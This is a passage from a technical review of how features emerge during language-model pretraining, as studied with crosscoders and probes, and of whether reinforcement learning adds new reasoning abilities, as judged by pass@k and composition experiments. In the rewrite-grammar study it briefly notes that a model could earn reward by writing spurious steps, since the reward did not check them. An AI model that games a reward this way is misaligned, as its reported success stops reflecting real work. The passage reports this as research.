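1. An encoder turns a into a long list of numbers, the code: z = σ(Ea + b). The function σ sets weak entries to zero, so only a few latents are active for any one token.
2. A decoder adds up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's entry in the code: â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c.

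Training adjusts the encoder weights E, the directions d and the offsets b and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the autoencoder for using many latents at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

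If each checkpoint had its own autoencoder, latent 500 at one checkpoint would have no connection with latent 500 at the next. A crosscoder avoids this by giving each token a single code for all checkpoints. It reads the activations a₁, a₂, …, a_T that T checkpoints produce for the same token, and rebuilds each of them with a separate set of directions:

z = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E_T a_T + b)

â_t = z₁d₁,t + z₂d₂,t + … + z_m d_m,t + c_t

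The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at all checkpoints and a penalty λΩ(z_i‖d_i,t‖) for every latent i at every checkpoint t. The function Ω increases with the size of the latent's contribution. The decoder norm, ‖d_i,t‖, is the length of the latent's direction at that checkpoint. If a latent doesn't help reconstruct the activations at a checkpoint, training shrinks its decoder norm there towards zero. Researchers therefore treat a large decoder norm as a sign that the feature exists at that checkpoint.

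Suppose a latent has the value 2 in the code for some token, and the crosscoder has learned these directions for it:

| Checkpoint | Direction | Decoder norm | Contribution to the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Middle | (3, 4) | 5 | (6, 8) |
| Late | (−4, 3) | 5 | (−8, 6) |

The feature appears between the early and middle checkpoints, then rotates 90 degrees without changing strength. At the late checkpoint, a probe that reads the feature's direction from the middle checkpoint gets 3 × (−8) + 4 × 6 = 0, but a new probe can read the feature as accurately as before. A rotated direction can therefore carry exactly the same information as the original.

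A decoder norm of zero doesn't prove that the information was missing, either. In the XOR example, the input bits determine XOR from the start, but a latent for XOR would have a decoder norm of zero until the hidden unit made XOR readable. A rising decoder norm can therefore be evidence of a new explicit variable, but not of new expressive power.

### Features that fade and features that form

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of each model's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The largest dictionaries had 98,304 latents for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

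Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialized network, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly declined. Others began to form at about step 1,000 and peaked at very different times, after either an abrupt or a gradual rise. Most of these emergent latents kept a substantial decoder norm in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a latent that formed then had to keep that norm at nearly all the remaining checkpoints to exceed 60%. The pattern also depended on depth, with most latents in the first two layers of Pythia-160M existing from the start.

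The near right-angle turn that most directions made around step 1,000 is evidence of rich training but, as the example shows, not of new information. The decoder norms are more informative. To check them, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether a given latent was active. The probes' error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87, so when a decoder norm grows, the feature usually becomes easier for later layers to read. This check is limited because the crosscoder computed the probes' labels from all the checkpoints together, and the early checkpoints might have divided up the same information differently.

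Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 emergent latents for complexity, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that runs through varied contexts. Latents that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ratings. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most latents for induction and for particular kinds of context appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

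The loss falls steeply well before step 1,000, when few of the emergent latents exist. Ge and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens in a sample of 10 million tokens. The predictions quickly matched both, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues call this early period a statistical learning phase and the later period a feature learning phase.

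They also measured how much room each latent has to itself:

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (u_i · d_j)²

where u_i is the direction d_i scaled to length 1. Two latents of equal length at right angles each score 1, while two that point the same way each score ½ because they share a dimension. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The researchers suggest that training squeezes the initial features together to make room for new ones.

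### Which features the model uses for grammar

To find out whether the model uses these latents, Ge and colleagues tested them on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, and let x̃ be a version of the sentence x with a singular subject. They estimated the contribution of latent i as

[z_i(x) − z_i(x̃)] × ∂m/∂z_i

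This is the change in the latent's activity between the two sentences, multiplied by the effect that a small change in that activity has on the verb. In practice they averaged this effect over ten points between x̃ and x.

Latents for plural nouns became important first. Latents that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the point where such a phrase ends, became important later, and several of these were the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of the top latents disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only a few tens restored it. On a harder task, working out who receives an object in a story about two people, removing the top latents hurt performance, but keeping only those latents didn't restore it.

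Unlike decoder norms alone, these interventions provide evidence that the model uses the latents. The order in which the latents appear also suggests a new composition, in which the model first recognises plurals and later learns to keep track of grammatical number across an intervening phrase. But all the latents come from a single layer, and the experiments don't show that the later ones build on the earlier ones.

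Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, concentrated on how a latent's importance for grammar changes. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 latents to three checkpoints at a time of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. For each latent, they estimated how far its removal would push the model from the right verb towards the wrong one, a quantity called the indirect effect (IE). They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

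RelIE_t = |IE_t| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

The table gives some of their results for Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, which correspond to about step 500, step 2,000 and the end of training. The descriptions are the researchers' own:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
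| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latents for particular word pieces mattered most early in training, but latents for grammatical categories later became more important. This shift continued after accuracy on agreement had levelled off above 90%, so two checkpoints with the same score can rely on different features.

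However, a share can be misleading. The figure of 0.99 for prepositions means that nearly all of this latent's effect on verb agreement came at the end, but the model may have recognised prepositions long before. The latent for "man" drops out at the middle checkpoint and then returns, perhaps because a different latent served the same function in between. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are partly subjective and their estimates of causal effects approximate.

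The multilingual model BLOOM showed a similar trend across languages. After 6 billion tokens, it had a latent for main verbs that responded only to English. By 341 billion tokens, the ten most important latents for number agreement overlapped considerably among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of Hindi's overlap came from latents for punctuation and brackets.

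Merging features in this way doesn't necessarily create a new explicit variable. If a model has one latent for English relative pronouns and another for French ones, a weighted sum of the two already gives "relative pronoun in either language", so a later layer could have read the shared category before any single latent represented it. A merged latent gives later layers new information only if it covers cases that the separate ones missed, and the experiments didn't test for this.

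### From a new latent to a new representation

Autoencoders find interpretable latents even in untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders fitted to trained Pythia models with autoencoders fitted to versions with random weights. A language model described each latent and was scored on how well it could use the description to recognise tokens that activate the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector at each occurrence, scores fell almost to chance.

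A random network turns the same word into a similar vector each time, which may explain why an autoencoder can find a latent for "cat" even though the network has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent in random and trained networks. Most latents in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, however deep the layer, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

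The fading features that Ge and colleagues found at random initialization are probably of this kind. Some of Bayazit and colleagues' early word-piece detectors may be too, though their earliest checkpoint in the table had already been trained for 500 steps. Latents for broader categories are less likely to have this origin.

A dictionary can also miss most of the features in the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by packing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. One of the three weaker types uses the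 same kind of threshold function as Ge and colleagues' crosscoders. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test crosscoders, but their result suggests that a feature missing from a dictionary may still be in the model.

They then fitted autoencoders to real language models while restricting parts of the dictionary to random values. In the most successful version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The restricted dictionaries did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

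| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A limit of 37 degrees still allows a good deal of learning, and dictionaries with frozen directions explained only 58% of the variance. Even so, good scores on these measures aren't enough to show that a dictionary has found the units a model uses. The editing test is the most worrying for studies of training, because it means that a successful intervention on a latent isn't enough to show this either.

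The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed and matched their latents as closely as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. By this standard, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%, and two smaller ones for Pythia-160M shared 42%. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many unmatched latents had good descriptions, so they weren't simply noise. Smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results across seeds.

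Using one crosscoder for all checkpoints avoids matching separate dictionaries, but it doesn't guarantee that a feature stays in one latent. Ge and colleagues found three latents in Pythia-160M that all responded to long repeated passages, each active during a different part of training. In larger dictionaries, more latents shared this feature, although exactly one was active at nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000. Anyone looking at a single latent would conclude that the model had acquired a new feature, when the crosscoder had only moved an existing one to a different latent. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. Some of the induction latents that appear late in Pythia-6.9B could have the same explanation. Comparisons of base and fine-tuned models have also shown that the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look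 as if it belongs to only one model.

### The output layer learns too

A model's output layer, or readout, also changes during training, and this can delay the first visible sign of a representation. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies its final hidden vector h by that token's row w in the readout. Between two checkpoints, the score therefore changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

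A model's predictions may improve because of a better hidden vector, a better readout, or both. Suppose the hidden vector is h = (1, 1), where the first number stands for "plural subject", and subtracting the readout row for "is" from the row for "are" gives (0.1, −0.3). The dot product of this difference with h is −0.2, so the model gives "is" the higher score. If the readout later changes so that the difference is (0.8, −0.3), the dot product is 0.5 and the model gives "are" the higher score, although the hidden vector is the same.

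In *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on the final hidden vectors of Pythia-6.9B could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by training step 512. The model itself still chose between verbs such as "is" and "are" at chance, and substituting the readout from any other intermediate checkpoint did no better. The researchers tested the probe on nouns that it hadn't seen in its own training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising nouns. Probes that received only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance.

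Subject number had thus become a new explicit variable, although it was not evident in the model's answers at that point. The result also complicates Ge and colleagues' division into two phases, because at least one grammatical feature was easy to read before step 1,000. The two studies covered different layers, and Ge and colleagues' dictionary may have missed early features, so it is safer to describe the first phase as "mostly statistics" than as "only statistics".

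He and colleagues also fitted crosscoders to the readout's weights instead of to activations. In all three Pythia models they examined, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Of 21 dictionaries with different settings, 20 showed the most change in this window and one in the window next to it. In Pythia-160M, simple probes on the readout's rows could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000.

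One experiment tested whether the readout itself causes the delay by training four models with 31 million parameters. Three of them differed only in how fast the readout learned. Making it learn four times as fast moved the typical peak of its features from step 64 to step 32, and making it four times slower moved the peak to step 128. With a slower readout, the models' predictions also took longer to catch up with what a probe could find in the hidden vectors. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. The readout's learning rate can therefore change when an ability becomes visible without much effect on how well the model finally predicts text, at least in models this small.

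### Which findings survive

Claims about the appearance of individual latents are the least secure, because they depend on the seed, the dictionary size and the choice of checkpoints. In one of He and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-1B's readout, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but the figure fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. Such percentages therefore depend on the choice of checkpoints as well as on the model. The drop doesn't mean the decay was an illusion, because an early peak can't show up in data that start after it.

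The broad reorganisation of Pythia around step 1,000 is much better supported, since it appears in both activations and readout weights and in dictionaries with many different settings. It may not generalise to other language models. In OLMo-2-7B, the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1 to 3% of the way through the main part of pretraining, but this window wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance. The learning-rate warm-up could also explain the timing in Pythia, because it ends at step 1,430, within the window in which the readout changes most. However, halving the warm-up in a 31-million-parameter model didn't shift when the readout's features typically peaked, which is some evidence against this explanation.

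Probes, which don't use dictionaries, also support the claim that training creates new explicit variables. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 12 properties, including parts of speech, types of names and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They adjusted each probe's score by subtracting the score of a control probe trained on random labels. The adjusted scores generally rose during pretraining and then levelled off.

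They also asked when the model's training puts pressure on each property. Let g be the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. If a probe uses k of the d dimensions, and a share π of the total squared gradient falls within them, the enrichment is

log₂(π / (k/d))

"Concept Energy" is this enrichment minus the same quantity for the control probe. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, for example, a random direction would receive 1/2,048 of the total on average. If the direction for a property receives 16 times that much and the control direction receives 4 times, the Concept Energy is 4 − 2 = 2.

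Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. For most properties with distinct categories, such as part of speech, it peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined. For some other properties, it rose again later. This supports the idea that many simple linguistic variables form early, before Bayazit and colleagues' latents for grammatical categories reach their greatest importance. Those later latents may reflect a change in how the model uses a category it could already recognise. But Wang and colleagues measured only where the loss is sensitive, and didn't test whether the pressure on a property causes the model to learn it.

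The hardest thing to establish at scale is still whether the model uses a variable. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, studied this by measuring how much of a layer's activity a model needs at each checkpoint. They split the activations of seven models into components in four ways, kept some components and turned down the rest, and ran the model on the result. They had to keep about 73% of the components when choosing them to rebuild the activations, but only about 7% when choosing them to preserve the model's predictions. With that 7%, next-token accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, even though the rebuilt activations were hardly closer to the originals than a constant average.

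Most of the variation in a layer therefore seems to matter little for the next token, whereas autoencoders and crosscoders are trained mainly to reproduce that variation. A prominent new latent may barely affect the model's predictions, while a small change missing from every dictionary may affect them a lot. Despite their title, Bernas and colleagues don't date when particular concepts become useful, because their method doesn't track individual components across checkpoints.

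## Whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it lacked

A model learns from human-written text in pretraining but from its own answers in reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can reward a solution only after the model has produced it. This is a reason to suspect that reinforcement learning merely selects among abilities the base model already has. To test this, researchers have to find out what the base model can do, not just what it usually does.

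### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with a set of tests. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's reasoning.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer i gets an advantage

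A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the problems just beyond a model's reach are therefore the ones it can learn least from.

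### What pass@k can and cannot show

Researchers usually measure a model's reach by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. The average pass@k over the two problems is:

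| Samples per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better than the base model at k = 1 and far worse at k = 256. Training made one existing solution more reliable and caused the model to lose another. If training had instead added solutions the base model lacked, the trained model should have kept its lead at large k.

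However, a failure at large k doesn't show that a solution is absent. A solution with a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives a pass@1024 of only about 1%, and the model would need about 69,000 samples for an even chance of producing it once. If k is too large, the test is meaningless, because even random tokens will eventually form a correct answer. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so in a literal sense no answer is absent from a base model, and it is more useful to ask how likely an answer is.

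A solution that a model produces once in 100,000 attempts is effectively absent for reinforcement learning. With eight answers per group, only about one group in 12,500 would contain it. Training can make it common only if something else, such as practice on easier problems, first raises its probability.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models with up to 32 billion parameters in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Over one training run, accuracy on the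 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A base model could have gained its lead by guessing final answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. The base model had 25 such problems in a set of school maths questions, and it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

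The trained models' answers had become less varied, but this explains only part of why they lost to the base models. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling as random as the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

They also asked how surprising the trained model's solutions were to the base model. Perplexity measures this by averaging the log-probability of an answer's tokens:

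perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. On two competition problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce these lines of reasoning. Perplexity is a weak test of this, though, because it is an average. If an answer of 1,000 tokens contains one decisive token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1%.

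The comparison with distillation, in which a model imitates worked solutions from a stronger model, is more persuasive. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities, so the lack of such a result after reinforcement learning is evidence that the range did not widen. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

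### Longer training and outside help

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that its base model had failed despite extensive sampling. Later researchers often cite it as the main counterexample to Yue and colleagues. The limits of pass@k apply here too, since a base model may fail every sample either because it can't produce a solution or because it does so very rarely.

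Cai and colleagues addressed the lack of a learning signal on hard problems more directly. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three sets of maths problems, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. A few of the teacher's solutions made a large difference, but because they supplied the missing methods, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find them.

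### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that earlier comparisons had used the wrong problems. If a base model can already solve most of a test with methods it has, training puts little pressure on it to develop a new one. They therefore built a task that let them control which skills the model had before reinforcement learning.

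Researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of characters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model couldn't guess from them what the functions did. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters and func_15 puts each character in angled quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»", while the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

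The model first learned each function separately. Yuan and colleagues then trained it further in one of three ways and tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage. One of the three was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates only its own correct answers:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
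| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

Practice on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four, from about 1% to 15%. For problems with one or two functions, the gap between the base and trained models shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. For harder problems, the gap widened. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. A test that mixes easy and hard problems could hide the widening gap on the hard ones.

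The models' mistakes also changed. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, in more than half of their wrong answers to three-function problems, the models ignored the combination altogether, for instance by applying only one function. Afterwards, this mistake disappeared, and most errors came from misapplying an individual function.

The new skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models that knew the basic operations of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions raised this to 35%, compared with about 20% for the same training on single string functions. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown did not improve at the game after training on string functions.

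This is good evidence for a new composition, because the researchers had taught the parts separately and training then combined them. It is weaker evidence that the ability to combine functions was new, because the model already solved about 5% of the three-function problems before reinforcement learning. Its pretraining data presumably also included a lot of code, which is full of nested functions. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to apply an existing, general ability to combine functions to the ones it had just learned.

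### Compressed steps in a rewrite grammar

Removing this uncertainty requires knowing everything the model saw in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial language with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one of up to three strings, and any of these strings can contract back into its letter. No two letters share a string, so each string can contract into only one letter.

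The researchers pretrained the model on long chains of random expansions and contractions, each applying a single rule. They then gave it words made by repeatedly expanding one letter, and it had to contract each word back to that letter. For example, three rules reduce "ndiq" to "a": nd → q gives "qiq", iq → s gives "qs", and qs → a gives "a".

The model earned a reward if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended on the right letter. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules, so the model could also earn it by cheating. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could classify every step it wrote:

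| Kind of step | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Single rule | ndiq → qiq | Applies nd → q |
| Macro | qiq → a | Applies iq → s and then qs → a in one step |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Applies nd → q and iq → s at the same time |
| Spurious | ndiq → b | Matches no sequence of rules |

The model could write at most 256 tokens per answer. At the first level of difficulty, a solution by single rules fitted within this limit. Each further level needed one more step than the level before, so single rules alone were no longer enough. Reinforcement learning used levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems from level 1, and the tests also included levels 4 and 5. The pretrained model solved the following shares of the test problems:

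| Samples per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems from the two hardest levels within 16 samples. There were only 16 test problems per level, so the zeros for levels 4 and 5 come from about 33,000 samples. An average success rate above roughly 1 in 11,000 is therefore unlikely, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 would usually have produced no successes either.

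The record of individual steps is stronger evidence than these zeros. Early in reinforcement learning, successful answers consisted mostly of single rules, which the model was learning to apply more reliably. Macros began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single rules near iteration 12,500. Parallel steps became common later. The model found new macros throughout training, fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

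Training still relied partly on selection, because the model had to write each macro by chance before a reward could reinforce it. But training selected short pieces rather than finished solutions. The model could later use a macro it had discovered on an easier problem to solve harder ones, including problems from levels that never appeared in training. Each macro is therefore a new composition that extends what the model can solve within its token limit, much as chunking does for Rule and Piantadosi's limited mind.

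### Why imitation did less well

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained copies of the model by rejection fine-tuning, on the same problems and with the same number of samples. These copies improved faster at first, then levelled off, and they fell furthest behind on the hardest problems. The copies also tried many shortcuts, but most were spurious.

The reason seems to be that GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose that n of the G answers to a problem are correct, and that a certain kind of step occurs in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. GRPO then makes the step more common if

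k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and a spurious step occurs in one correct answer and both wrong ones. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and copies everything in the correct ones, including the spurious step. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction, which helps explain why imitation works well early on.

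Pretraining also mattered. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining data, the model never came to rely on macros. The same happened when contractions were as frequent overall as in a more successful version but fewer occurred in a row. The model apparently had to see reductions carried out over several steps before it could learn to compress them. Such short chains are a weak form of the procedure it eventually learned, so reinforcement learning did not build that procedure from isolated rules alone.

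### The same test in a pretrained language model

In the rewrite grammar, every macro is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised the useful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and a task in which names changed from problem to problem. The model had to simplify circuits built from logical operations such as AND, OR and XOR. Its pretraining had probably covered logic, so the researchers replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary tokens. They then taught the model what the tokens meant and how to eliminate one operation at a time.

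Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 samples. Afterwards, with 16 samples, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of increasing difficulty. Each of these successes used at least one valid macro, and none contained an invalid step.

The table shows how often the trained model used four kinds of macro correctly on test circuits where they applied. X and Y can stand for any part of a circuit, ⊕ means XOR, ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT:

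| Macro | Needed during reinforcement learning? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model can't have memorised the first two macros as strings, since the names kept changing. The third resembles them, because Y ⊕ Y is always 0 and the model only has to remove a constant. The fourth requires a different idea, and the model never used it. Reinforcement learning therefore produced reusable operations that also worked on a similar macro, but didn't give the model a general grasp of simplification.

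Qwen3-4B may still have recognised familiar logic behind the arbitrary tokens, and its training may have revived something it had learned in pretraining. The researchers examined only the text the models produced, so their experiments don't show whether the networks encoded any new explicit variable, or how a network carries out two rules in one step.

### When models fail to combine what they know

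Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers renamed so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Before reinforcement learning, the model studied worked examples that went forwards through the operations, backwards through them, or a mixture of both. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine operations:

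| Method in the worked examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods quickly learned which one suited each problem. The researchers saw no new method emerge in any run. Training made the existing methods more reliable, but only when the problems were harder than the worked examples.

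They then tested composition with multi-part problems, where each part required the answer to the previous one. When the worked examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts. Without two-part examples, it did not improve accuracy, although the model could solve each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

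Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile such results. According to Qu, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model has the individual skills a problem needs, and on whether it ever samples a complete solution. This gives three regimes:

| Regime | Individual skills | Complete solutions | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
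| Amplification | Available | Common enough to sample | Makes existing solutions more reliable |
| Composition-limited | Available | Rare or never sampled | Can teach the combination if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing | Rare or never sampled | Little, unless other training supplies the missing skill |

Qu tested this in November 2026 with three small language models and two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 58213 gives 82135 and then 12135. Each problem used both operations in a sequence of two to four steps.

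Models that had learned only F never solved a problem, before or after reinforcement learning. Models that had learned F and G separately carried out each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, two of the three models still solved none. But when those two had first seen 100 worked examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy from about 5% to 31% and the other's from 6% to 45%.

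The third model, Google's Gemma-3-1B, went from 0% to 48% without any such examples. Qu later found that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, a model would score zero on the 150 test problems about two times in three. In that case, Gemma would already have been able to combine the operations, but would have done so too rarely for the test to detect. Training apparently needed only a few lucky successes to build on.

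The regimes fit the earlier studies fairly well. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that base models could already solve, which is where one would expect amplification. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of functions, and Abdulsalam and colleagues used mostly problems that fitted the token limit, so models in both studies could earn some rewards early on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used only problems with at least three parts for reinforcement learning, so their model may never have completed one by chance. Qu did not test this explanation on their task.

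The framework is less informative than it may look, because it follows almost directly from the GRPO formula that a model can't learn from a problem it always fails. Qu also acknowledges that the measure of individual skills has not yet been shown to improve predictions beyond the measure of complete solutions. Testing a skill in isolation can also miss one that a model has only in context. After 300 worked examples of combined operations, models that had never practised G alone sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution, but still almost always failed when asked to apply it by itself.

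### Reliable steps and new combinations

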